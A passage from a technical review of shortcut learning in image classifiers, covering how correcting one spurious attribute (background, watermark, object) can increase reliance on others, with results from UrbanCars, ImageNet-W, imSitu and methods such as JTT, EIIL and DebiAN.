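Removing the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark was misleading, and removing the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on images where only the background was misleading. Both losses disappeared when both shortcuts were removed. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, showed the same pattern when its image features were frozen and only a new last layer was trained. Its losses were larger, at 6.7 and 10.3 points.

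Unlike in the worked example, joint-unbiased accuracy rose at every step, because the gain in CC was much larger than the loss elsewhere. Swapping the bird for one of the other type moved the score by 9.3 on average, compared with 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. If every image had these average values, the bird would outweigh both shortcuts combined and the model would classify every group correctly. The errors came from images where the bird affected the score less than average or the shortcuts affected it more. The rule therefore predicted which groups would lose accuracy, but the average saliences were not enough to predict how much they would lose.

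The effect of the remaining shortcut on the score also grew in this test, from 2.6 to 3.3 for the watermark and from 4.4 to 5.0 for the background. In the logistic model it would have stayed the same. The scale of the scores varies between trained networks, so this is only weak evidence that the networks relied more on the remaining shortcut. Still, loss of support may not be the whole explanation.

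The rule has other limits. It assumes that the labels are equally common, and Alavi showed that the rarer label's margin shrinks when they are not. If that label makes up 21% of the data, as waterbirds did here, its margin falls by 1.32. The model also gives each attribute a separate input, but in a real network the directions that encode two attributes can overlap. In every image test, the attributes were independent within each class because Alavi had planted them that way.

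### How rebalancing can strengthen another correlation

In real data, attributes are often associated even within a class. Reweighting the data to balance one of them can then strengthen the correlation between another and the label. Consider an invented dataset, not taken from any study, in which the background is aligned in 90% of the images of each class and the object in 60%. The two are negatively associated, and no image conflicts on both:

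| Group | Share before balancing | Share after balancing the background |
|---|---|---|
| GG: both aligned | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GC: only the object conflicting | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| CG: only the background conflicting | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| CC: both conflicting | 0 | 0 |

To balance the background, a developer gives images with an aligned background half of the total weight and images with a conflicting one the other half. The object is aligned in 0.50/0.90, or 56%, of the images with an aligned background and in all of those with a conflicting one. Its overall agreement with the label is now

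$$0.5 \times \frac{0.50}{0.90} + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.78$$

Before, it was 0.60. In general, let r be the share of images with an aligned background. Let q_a be the share of those images in which the object is aligned too, and q_c the same share among images with a conflicting background. Balancing the background changes the object's agreement with the label by

$$\left(r-\tfrac12\right)(q_c-q_a)$$

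Since r is above one half, the agreement rises if the object is aligned more often when the background conflicts, falls if the two attributes tend to be aligned together, and stays the same if they are independent.

This encourages the classifier to rely more on the object. When the background and object point to different labels, the background was correct four times as often as the object before balancing, but the object is correct 2.25 times as often as the background afterwards. The change makes GC images harder to classify, because their objects point to the wrong label. A core feature that is correct 90% of the time would still outweigh the object, but with one that is correct less than 69% of the time, the classifier would go from right to wrong on GC.

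Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing data often does not have the same effect as removing only the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as regularisation. They recommend working out how the variables in a task cause one another before balancing the data.

Reweighting causes this problem because it changes how much each image counts. Editing the images to randomise the background would leave the object's agreement at 0.60, although the classifier could still lose the background as supporting evidence. Exact rebalancing cannot strengthen the other correlation in UrbanCars or MultiCelebA, because the two attributes are almost exactly independent within each class. On other data, a developer can check whether reweighting strengthens another correlation before training by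 recomputing every attribute's agreement with the label under the new weights.

### How limited data can increase reliance

A remaining shortcut can also gain weight when different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear regression with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assumed that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in simple cases.

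One of their examples has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the true answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. There are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so both spurious features equal 1 and y = 2. The weights on z₁, s₁ and s₂ must add up to 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 2/3. Without s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ are 1 each, so removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other by half.

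After substituting the definitions of s₁ and s₂, the model with both spurious features predicts 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model with s₁ alone predicts 2z₁ − 3z₂. The true coefficient of z₂ is 2, so removing s₂ increases errors on inputs that vary mainly in z₂. It reduces errors on inputs that vary mainly in z₃, whose coefficient moves from −2 to 0.

Alavi found something similar in classification when the core feature and the remaining shortcuts are never wrong in training. Gradient descent then tends towards the weights that separate the classes by the widest margin, which use every useful feature. The margin rule still holds, but salience is now the square of a feature's magnitude in the input. In one simulation, the core feature had magnitude 1 and the shortcuts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Removing the strongest shortcut raised the normalised weight on the 0.8 shortcut from 0.467 to 0.548. The weight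 on the core feature grew by the same proportion, but the classifier began to fail where both remaining shortcuts were misleading. Before the removal, the core feature and the strongest shortcut, which was aligned, had a combined salience of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, against 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 for the misleading shortcuts. Afterwards, the core feature's salience of 1 was less than their 1.13. A higher measured weight on a shortcut is therefore not enough to show that the increase caused the new errors.

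Khani and Liang also tested their prediction on CelebA. They trained a small network on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, and gave it labels for earrings and hair colour as extra inputs. Withholding the hair colour label lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and from 81.8% to 79.6% for people with lipstick but no earrings. In both groups, the earrings label suggests the wrong answer. The row labels in the results table name different attributes, but the figures match the paper's other results for earrings. The changes are small, but they are averages over 50 runs, so they are unlikely to be noise. The experiment removed only the label, so the photographs still showed each person's hair.

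Their explanation implies that more data should reduce the problem, because it leaves fewer weights undetermined. They confirmed part of this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit was a spurious cue to the first. The difference in accuracy between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. The experiment had only one spurious feature, so it did not test whether more data also keeps a second one from gaining weight.

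### Which shortcuts a developer has to remove

In Alavi's model, every group is right once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined:

$$s_c > \sum_{j\ \text{not removed}} s_j$$

Removing shortcuts from most to least salient until this condition holds gives the smallest sufficient set. Suppose that age in the face example is right only 80% of the time, which gives it a salience of 1.39. Plain training still fails only in CC. Removing gender, the stronger shortcut, leaves 2.20 against 1.39 for age. The classifier is then right in every group, and joint-unbiased accuracy would be 100%. Removing age instead leaves 2.20 against 2.94 for gender. The classifier then fails wherever gender is misleading, and joint-unbiased accuracy would be 50%.

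A developer can't determine these saliences from the training data alone, because one attribute may be much easier for a network to detect than another. In the cat and dog experiment, all four shortcuts matched the label equally often, yet changing the corner patch moved the plainly trained networks' scores about twice as much as changing the tint. The animal itself was less salient than any single shortcut, so by this condition only removing all four would be enough.

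Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, also looked for a sufficient set of shortcuts, but they asked which attributes can act as shortcuts at all. In their running example, a classifier detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, with records of each patient's history and the camera. Camera quality affects the image, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. High sugar intake is correlated with the disease but probably doesn't affect how the retina looks except through the disease, so it needs no correction. They proved that, under their causal assumptions, it is enough to make the label independent of all the attributes that directly affect the image, taken together.

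Their method finds these attributes with statistical tests. It first discards any attribute that is unrelated to the label once the others are known. It then trains a network to predict the remaining attributes from the image, and keeps those still related to the network's output when the label and the other attributes are held fixed. Zheng and Makar tried this on bird photographs with two real shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitated camera faults, and ten attributes that were related to the label but not visible in the image. The method selected exactly the two real shortcuts in all ten runs, while the same tests applied directly to the images did so in only one. When the association between the shortcuts and the label was reversed at test time, correcting for the two selected attributes also worked better than correcting for all twelve, which makes the weights less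 stable.

A short list of attributes is also easier to balance jointly, because there are fewer combinations to fill. Every combination of attribute values that occurs in the data must occur with every label, since weighting cannot add examples to an empty group. The invented dataset with backgrounds and objects fails this requirement because it has no images in CC. A developer could balance either the background or the object alone, but would need new or edited images to balance both.

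## Correcting some shortcuts and leaving others

Developers often have labels, or a way of editing the images, for only one bias attribute. They may not have recorded the others, or even noticed them. Standard tests mainly check for particular known shortcuts, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested this situation on UrbanCars by giving debiasing methods labels for only one of its two bias attributes.

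### Labels for one attribute on UrbanCars

The experiment tested four methods that need attribute labels: GroupDRO (reweighting), DI (separate classifiers), SUBG (discarding images) and DFR (retraining the last layer). Plain training used the labels only to decide when to stop. The table gives averages over six runs. The joint-unbiased accuracies are calculated from the gaps published in the paper, which does not report the accuracies themselves.

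| Labels for | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Plain training | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 | 74.6 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 74.5 |
| Background | DI | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | 82.5 |
| Background | SUBG | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 | 75.4 |
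| Background | DFR | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 | 77.2 |
| Object | Plain training | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 | 74.2 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 74.5 |
| Object | DI | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 | 77.4 |
| Object | SUBG | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 | 63.9 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 | 74.7 |

All eight corrections narrowed the gap for the labelled attribute and widened the gap for the other, but with labels for both attributes, every gap was narrower than under plain training. All eight also raised accuracy in CC, from about 29% to between 31% and 70%. The margin rule predicts this because images in CC have no support from an aligned attribute to lose.

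The effect on joint-unbiased accuracy varied much more. With background labels, GroupDRO raised accuracy by 8.6 points in CG and 10.2 in CC, but lowered it by 17.4 in GC and 1.6 in GG. These changes almost cancel, so average accuracy with all groups weighted equally was no better than with plain training. The model also still used the background, although its background gap was only −4.2. Among images with a conflicting object, accuracy was 69.1% when the background was aligned and 39.5% when it was not.

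DI with background labels shows that a partial correction can be worthwhile. Its accuracy hardly depended on the background, staying at 96–97% when the object was aligned and 68–70% when the object was conflicting. Accuracy fell by 19 points in GC but rose by 40 points in CC, and joint-unbiased accuracy rose by about eight points.

SUBG with object labels did the most harm. It scored about 96% when the background was aligned and only 31–33% when it was conflicting, so the background largely decided the prediction. Losing the object as a cue would not explain a drop this large. If losing that cue changed nothing else, and the model's scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in every group, accuracy on images with a conflicting background would be about 57%. DI with object labels came close to that, at 58%.

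Lack of data may explain part of SUBG's extra loss. The training set has 4,000 images per class, and 5% of them have a conflicting object, so SUBG kept 200 images in each of four groups, or 800 out of 8,000. Only about 40 of those would have had a conflicting background. But SUBG trained on just as few images when it had background labels, and its accuracy on images with a conflicting object was then 56–57%, not far below the 61% that the same calculation gives. Perhaps a network needs fewer images to learn the background than to learn the object.

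Li and colleagues gave no error bars, but Alavi's 2026 rerun of UrbanCars gives some indication of the likely noise. The gaps for GroupDRO and DFR in that rerun had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.9 points between runs. Alavi gave both methods labels for both attributes, so the rerun did not repeat the one-label experiment. If the 2023 runs varied as little, the large changes in the table are certainly real, and DFR's smaller ones probably are too.

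Alavi's bird photographs with a background and a watermark provide newer evidence on correcting a single attribute. The losses described earlier, 3.8 points after removing the background and 5.7 after removing the watermark, had standard deviations of only 0.3 and 0.4 over five runs. They were much smaller than the 17 to 49 points that GroupDRO, DI and SUBG lost on UrbanCars when the unlabelled attribute was conflicting, but no smaller than DFR's losses of about 3 and 4 points. Joint-unbiased accuracy rose after either removal, probably because the network recognised the birds well. When both attributes were conflicting, plain training scored 66.5% on the bird photographs, compared with 29% on UrbanCars.

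### Augmentation on UrbanCars

Some kinds of augmentation are general-purpose and aim only to improve accuracy. Li and colleagues tested five such augmentation and regularisation methods on UrbanCars, along with CF+F, which targets everything around the car:

- **Mixup** blends pairs of images and their labels.
- **CutMix** pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
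- **Cutout** blanks out a rectangle.
- **AugMix** combines several randomly distorted copies of an image.
- **Spectral decoupling** leaves the images alone and penalises large output scores.
- **CF+F** creates one copy of the image with the car greyed out and another with random noise around the car.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
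|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 74.1 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 | 77.7 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 63.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 | 73.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 | 75.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 | 83.9 |
| CF+F | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 | 88.3 |

CutMix had by far the worst side effect. It more than halved the object gap but almost tripled the background gap, and accuracy in CC fell to about 10%, possibly because a pasted rectangle can hide the car or the object while part of the original background usually stays visible. A developer who added CutMix as a routine way to improve accuracy would see in-distribution accuracy fall by only one point.

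Li and colleagues count any wider gap as greater reliance, so Cutout, AugMix and CF+F all failed by their standard, although the gaps in question widened by less than a point. This standard is most clearly misleading for CF+F, whose background gap grew from −15.3 to −16.0 while accuracy in CC rose from 28% to 77% and joint-unbiased accuracy rose by 14 points. The paper gives no error bars for these results either. All these methods also used validation-set labels for both attributes to decide when to stop training, so a developer without those labels might do worse.

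### How ImageNet-W was found and built

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the carton class had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, showed that a ResNet-50 focused on the watermark. None of the carton images in the validation set had one, and the network's accuracy on them was 48%, compared with 76% over all classes.

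This was only suggestive, because the watermark lies over the carton and a saliency map cannot easily separate the two. ImageNet-W tests the watermark's effect directly by adding a semi-transparent white one, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, to the centre of every validation image. The watermark raised the ResNet-50's average predicted probability of "carton" from 0.07% to 7.6% across all classes, and by 42 percentage points on real cartons.

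The 26.7-point fall in overall accuracy probably overstates the effect of the carton shortcut. If the probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points on average, many of the new errors must have been predictions of other classes, perhaps because the watermark covers part of the image. The fall also depends on the watermark's wording, and the researchers chose the text with the largest effect of those they tried. Six Chinese numerals lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, the English word "shortcut" by 6.4 and a Japanese text by 2.7. The network did respond to watermarks it had never seen, but ImageNet-W measures close to the worst case among the watermarks tested.

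### Correcting one ImageNet shortcut at a time

Li and colleagues then used three augmentations, each aimed at one shortcut. Watermark augmentation adds random characters at random positions. Texture augmentation redraws photographs in the style of paintings, which changes the texture but preserves the shapes. Background augmentation cuts out the main object and pastes it onto a background from another class. In each case they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50.

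The carton gap is the watermark gap measured only on cartons, and a smaller increase is better. The texture gap is accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, a set of restyled photographs, minus accuracy on the original photographs. The background gap compares accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from random classes with accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from their own class.

| Augmentation | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
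|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Watermark | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Texture | 75.94 | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Background | 76.03 | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each augmentation narrowed its own gap, but only the watermark correction was large. Side effects were also small. Apart from the carton gap, the gaps that widened did so by at most 0.53 points, or 2–9% of their values without augmentation. The carton gap rose from 30 to 36 points with texture and background augmentation, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this is a difference of three images. Without error bars, these results are weak evidence that correcting one shortcut made another worse. However, background augmentation narrowed the background gap by only 0.52 points, about as much as texture augmentation widened it (0.47 points).

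The general-purpose methods gave similar results on ImageNet. AugMix had the largest side effect on the background gap, from −5.19 to −5.85.

Effects were larger when the whole network trained on restyled images. Its texture gap almost disappeared, at −4.3, while its carton gap was 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, and its background gap was −7.8, compared with −5.5. But it was also a weaker classifier in general, with 60% accuracy on ordinary photographs, down from 76%. The carton gap may have grown because restyling preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more. Background augmentation also leaves the watermark in place, since it lies over the object. Because of such conflicts, the researchers trained a separate last layer for each augmentation.

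Leaving a shortcut uncorrected also makes editing mistakes more harmful. Alavi tested this by replacing some birds with birds of the other type without changing the label, as a faulty image editor might. When the background was the only shortcut corrected, faulty edits in 5% of images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts corrected, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% at a 10% error rate.

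In the linear model, faulty edits lower the salience of the core feature. If the core feature is right for a fraction r_c of the original images and a fraction δ of the edits are faulty, it is right for only

$$r_c(1-\delta) + (1-r_c)\,\delta$$

of the edited images. In the face example, suppose that the cheekbones are right 90% of the time, and that age, right 80% of the time, is the only remaining shortcut. The classifier gets every group right as long as fewer than 12.5% of the edits are faulty. If age were corrected too, the limit would be 50%. For the birds, Alavi's first predictions were 10% with one shortcut left and 50% with none, which proved too optimistic. Allowing for the smaller number of waterbirds gave 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy actually collapsed, but Alavi derived that adjustment after seeing the results.

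### Large pretrained models in 2023

Li and colleagues also asked whether training on more data or without labels had already solved the problem. The table compares five models that all use the vision transformer architecture ViT-B/16. SWAG learned from 3.6 billion Instagram images. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and MoCo v3 learned to match different views of the same image. "Last layer" means that only the model's last layer was trained on ImageNet labels. The accuracies on restyled images are calculated from the published gaps.

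| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Texture gap | Accuracy on restyled images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on ImageNet | 81.07 | −6.69 | −62.60 | 18.5 | −5.36 |
| SWAG, last layer | 81.89 | −7.76 | −67.33 | 14.6 | −10.39 |
| SWAG, whole network | 85.29 | −5.43 | −66.99 | 18.3 | −4.44 |
| MAE, whole network | 83.72 | −4.60 | −65.20 | 18.5 | −4.45 |
| MoCo v3, last layer | 76.65 | −16.0 | −63.36 | 13.3 | −7.80 |

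SWAG's background gap nearly doubled when only the last layer was trained, but it was narrower than the baseline's when the whole network was trained. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, the model with only the last layer trained had a much smaller gap than standard training, at −19.8 points against −50.4.

Some of the other apparent failures come from how the gap is defined. The paper lists MAE and the fully trained SWAG as relying more on texture, but both were about as accurate as the standard model on restyled images. Their gaps were wider because they were more accurate on ordinary photographs. With the larger ViT-L architecture, MAE again had a wider texture gap than the standard model, even though it was more accurate on restyled images (23.5% against 18.2%).

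CLIP, which matches images with captions, had no wider gap than the standard ViT-L model in any of these tests, but adding the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 points. LAION, one of the caption datasets used to train CLIP models, also contains watermarked cartons, so collecting more web images had not removed the correlation. All these models are several generations old, and comparisons between them mix differences in data, training method and accuracy. Alavi's 2026 tests provide more direct evidence that correcting one shortcut in a CLIP model can still lower accuracy where the other is misleading.

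### Combinations that single-attribute corrections miss

Balancing each attribute separately can leave their combinations unbalanced. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) gives an example from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities and locations. Images of unloading show more men than women, as do indoor images, but images of unloading indoors show more women. The men are often unloading packages outdoors, while the women are often unloading laundry or dishes indoors.

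The study examined *bias amplification*, in which a model's predictions exaggerate an association in its training data. For a combination of attributes m and a gender g, let N(m, g) be the number of images that show both. The bias score is the share of images with m that show gender g:

$$b(m,g)=\frac{N(m,g)}{\sum_{g'}N(m,g')}$$

The researchers computed this score from the training labels and from the model's predictions on test images. Their main measure averages the absolute difference between the two scores over all combinations, counting only genders that are over-represented with a combination in training. Earlier measures used one attribute at a time and added positive and negative differences, so these could cancel out.

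In a test on handwritten digits, the new measure detected a bias that the earlier ones did not. The researchers divided the digits into two groups and turned three corner pixels white in some images. Each white pixel alone was equally common in both groups, but 80% of the images with a certain pair of them belonged to one group. The trained model assigned 92% of the images with that pair to that group. The single-attribute measures were all zero, while the new one was 9.2 after multiplying by 100.

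Zhao and colleagues then tested DI and four other mitigation methods on imSitu and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Oversampling repeats images to balance gender for each attribute separately. Corpus constraints adjust predictions to keep gender ratios close to those in training. Adversarial training tries to remove gender information from the network's features, and data repair discards some images to weaken the association with gender. The table gives averages and 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

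| Method | COCO, single attributes | COCO, all combinations | imSitu, single attributes | imSitu, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | −0.6 ± 0.3 | 14.5 ± 0.6 | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 37.5 ± 0.1 |
| Oversampling | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 14.0 ± 0.4 | −4.5 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 0.1 |
| Corpus constraints | 3.8 ± 1.7 | 14.9 ± 1.1 | −1.4 ± 0.3 | 35.4 ± 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | −0.7 ± 0.9 | 17.1 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 38.7 ± 0.3 |
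| DI | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 12.6 ± 0.8 | 10.2 ± 0.9 | 37.5 ± 0.4 |
| Data repair | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 17.2 ± 0.3 | −1.8 ± 0.1 | 16.2 ± 0.1 |

On COCO, data repair brought the single-attribute measure closer to zero but increased amplification over all combinations from 14.5 to 17.2. On imSitu, data repair cut amplification over all combinations by more than half. Adversarial training increased it on both datasets, and oversampling made little difference on either. No method was reliably best, and a good single-attribute score did not predict a good score over all combinations.

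Opposite changes cancel in the single-attribute measure but not in the other, so the columns are not directly comparable. On an oversampled version of COCO, the single-attribute measure was −1.9 with cancellation and 5.5 without it, compared with 21.9 for all combinations. On CelebA, where the groups were hair colours instead of genders, single attributes scored higher than all combinations even without cancellation (27.4 against 23.1). The study measured how often attributes and genders appear together in the predictions, so its results do not show whether accuracy fell in any conflicting group.

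Zhao and colleagues concluded that balancing every combination of attributes is probably infeasible when a dataset has many, and suggested adding synthetic images instead. A developer who can label only one or two attributes therefore has to choose them carefully.

### Which attribute to label first

It is best to label a small test set for every suspected attribute before labelling the training data for any of them. Which shortcuts to correct then depends partly on which correlations are likely to fail in use. For example, suppose that backgrounds no longer match the type of car in the new setting, but objects still match it 95% of the time. Based on their group accuracies, GroupDRO with background labels would score 92.8% and plain training 89.6%. If instead objects stopped matching and backgrounds still matched 95% of the time, GroupDRO would score 82.6% and plain training 91.1%.

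If several correlations may fail, the developer should usually begin with the most salient one. In Alavi's linear model, giving an attribute a random value leaves half of the images unchanged and changes the scores of the others by twice the attribute's salience. The average change in score therefore equals the salience, so the developer can rank attributes by this change and correct them in that order. In simulations, the procedure recovered the correct order in 94–98% of cases. It requires only enough edited images to test the model.

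The UrbanCars results fit this advice. In Alavi's rerun, swapping the background changed the score of the model with standard training by about 5.0 on average, and swapping the object changed it by about 4.5. In the 2023 experiment, DI, SUBG and DFR reached higher joint-unbiased accuracy with background labels than with object labels, while GroupDRO did equally well with either.

A developer without edited images can compare a plainly trained model's accuracy in CG and GC. On MultiCelebA, accuracy was 31 points lower when only gender was conflicting than when only age was, so gender should clearly be corrected first. Small differences are less reliable. In the UrbanCars rerun, accuracy was slightly lower when only the object was conflicting than when only the background was, but swapping the background changed the score more than swapping the object. When two attributes are this close in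 strength, the developer should plan to label both.

Correcting only the strongest shortcut may not be enough. In one of Alavi's simulated examples, the core feature is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. By the margin rule, plain training gets six of the eight groups right. Removing the strongest shortcut lowers that to four, because the second shortcut still outweighs the core feature. Removing the second as well gets all eight right, so the third needs no correction.

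Real networks may not follow the ranking exactly. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a debiasing method for transformers, suggests that a strong shortcut may have less influence when a weak one is also present, and leaves such interactions to future work. The developer should therefore measure every attribute again after each correction, and compare every group's accuracy with its accuracy under plain training before deciding whether to keep the correction.

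## Methods that guess the shortcuts from a biased model

LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN do not need attribute labels for the training images because they use a biased model, the reference, to find the conflicting examples. When there are several bias attributes, the reference may have learned only one of the shortcuts, in which case the method corrects only that one.

### How the four methods find and use conflicting examples

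LfF trains two networks side by side. The biased network uses a loss that gives more influence to examples it already predicts well, so it quickly settles on whatever is easiest to learn. LfF treats an example as conflicting if the biased network's loss on it is high compared with the other network's. Writing ℓ_B for the loss of the biased network and ℓ_D for that of the network being debiased, example i gets the weight

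$$w_i = \frac{\ell_B(x_i, y_i)}{\ell_B(x_i, y_i) + \ell_D(x_i, y_i)}$$

in the training of the second network. If the two losses are 3 and 0.5, the weight is 0.86. If they are 0.05 and 0.5, it is 0.09.

JTT trains an ordinary network for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and collects the set E of training examples that it misclassifies. It then trains a new network in which each of those examples counts λ times:

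$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The stopping point matters because a network that trains long enough also fits the conflicting examples, which leaves E nearly empty. In the 2026 tests on UrbanCars, Alavi stopped the first network after one epoch and set λ to 100.

EIIL also starts from a briefly trained network but looks at its scores instead of its errors. It divides the training examples into two "environments" in which the network's confidence is wrong in opposite ways. Let f(x_i) be the network's fixed scores for example i, and q_i(e) the probability of placing that example in environment e. EIIL chooses the probabilities to maximise

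$$\sum_{e=1}^{2} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell(w f(x_i), y_i) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

The derivative measures how the loss would change if all the scores were slightly larger. Larger scores lower the loss on aligned examples, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and raise it on conflicting ones. These effects cancel in a mixed environment, so the squared derivative is largest when the two kinds of example are in separate environments. EIIL then passes the environments to a method that normally needs attribute labels. Alavi used GroupDRO, while *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) used invariant risk minimisation, which penalises the same squared derivative during training.

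That 2022 paper introduced DebiAN, which has no fixed reference. A second network, the discoverer, examines the current classifier and looks for a division of each class into two groups that the classifier treats differently. Let p_i be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of image i, and b_i the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to group 1. The average confidence in each group is

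$$P_1 = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i}{\sum_i b_i}, \qquad P_0 = \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)\, p_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}$$

The discoverer minimises −log|P₁ − P₀|, plus a penalty that stops it from putting every image in one group. The classifier then trains with each image's loss multiplied by one plus the probability that the image belongs to the group on which the classifier is less confident. The two networks train alternately, so the discoverer can find another shortcut once the classifier has stopped using the first.

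DebiAN's weights lie between 1 and 2, so it corrects much less strongly than JTT. Suppose the discoverer identified every image in UrbanCars whose background conflicts with its label. Doubling the weight of those images would lower the background's agreement with the label only from 95% to about 90%. JTT, with a perfect reference and a λ of 100, would lower it to 16%, so the background would usually point to the wrong label.

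### Why one reference tends to expose one shortcut

If a reference model classifies cars by background alone, it misclassifies exactly the 5% of training images whose background is conflicting, so its errors serve as correct background labels. They carry no information about the object, which is aligned in 95% of both the misclassified images and the rest. Giving the misclassified images more weight therefore leaves the object as predictive as before. The developer has then corrected only for the background, with the same side effects that GroupDRO and similar methods had when they received only background labels.

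JTT and LfF both assume that a network learns shortcuts before the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the spurious feature, agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The network's weight on this input grows exponentially at the start of training. Once the network is confident on aligned examples, their loss is too small to drive much further learning. If conflicting examples are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even when the network has enough data that it would have learned the core feature if there were no shortcut.

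In simulations with more conflicting examples, the network did learn the core feature later, using a largely separate set of neurons, and kept the shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a simple condition for the order of learning in a linearised network. If a fraction α of the examples are aligned, the network learns the shortcut first when

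$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the input. Both analyses consider a single shortcut, but they suggest what happens with two. After a network has learned the background, most of the remaining loss comes from images where the background misleads. The object gives the right answer in 95% of those, so it is probably the next thing the network learns.

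The UrbanCars training curve from 2023 fits this account. Li and colleagues trained a network in the standard way and compared its predictions with the type of background, object and car in each validation image. The validation set is balanced, so predictions would agree 50% of the time with a cue the network doesn't use.

| Agreement of predictions with | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
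| Background | 82.6% | 71.2% |
| Object | 60.6% | 71.0% |
| Car type (the correct label) | 55.2% | 63.4% |

The network's accuracy on images with a conflicting background can also be calculated from these figures. With equal groups and two classes, it equals the agreement with the car type minus the agreement with the background, plus 50 percentage points. After epoch 1 it was 22.6%, compared with 44.6% for images with a conflicting object. Among images with exactly one conflicting attribute, the network must have misclassified 55–68% of those with a conflicting background and 11–24% of those with a conflicting object. Its errors were therefore a fairly good guide to which images had a conflicting background, but a poor guide to which had a conflicting object.

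After epoch 2, the same calculation gives 42.2% accuracy with a conflicting background and 42.4% with a conflicting object, so the network's errors should have exposed the two shortcuts about equally.

### Results on UrbanCars in 2023

Li and colleagues ran JTT and EIIL with references stopped after one and two epochs. The joint-unbiased accuracies are calculated from the published gaps.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
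|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 74.1 |
| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 | 74.3 |
| JTT, epoch 1 | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 | 80.8 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 | 77.5 |
| JTT, epoch 2 | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 | 74.8 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 | 76.4 |
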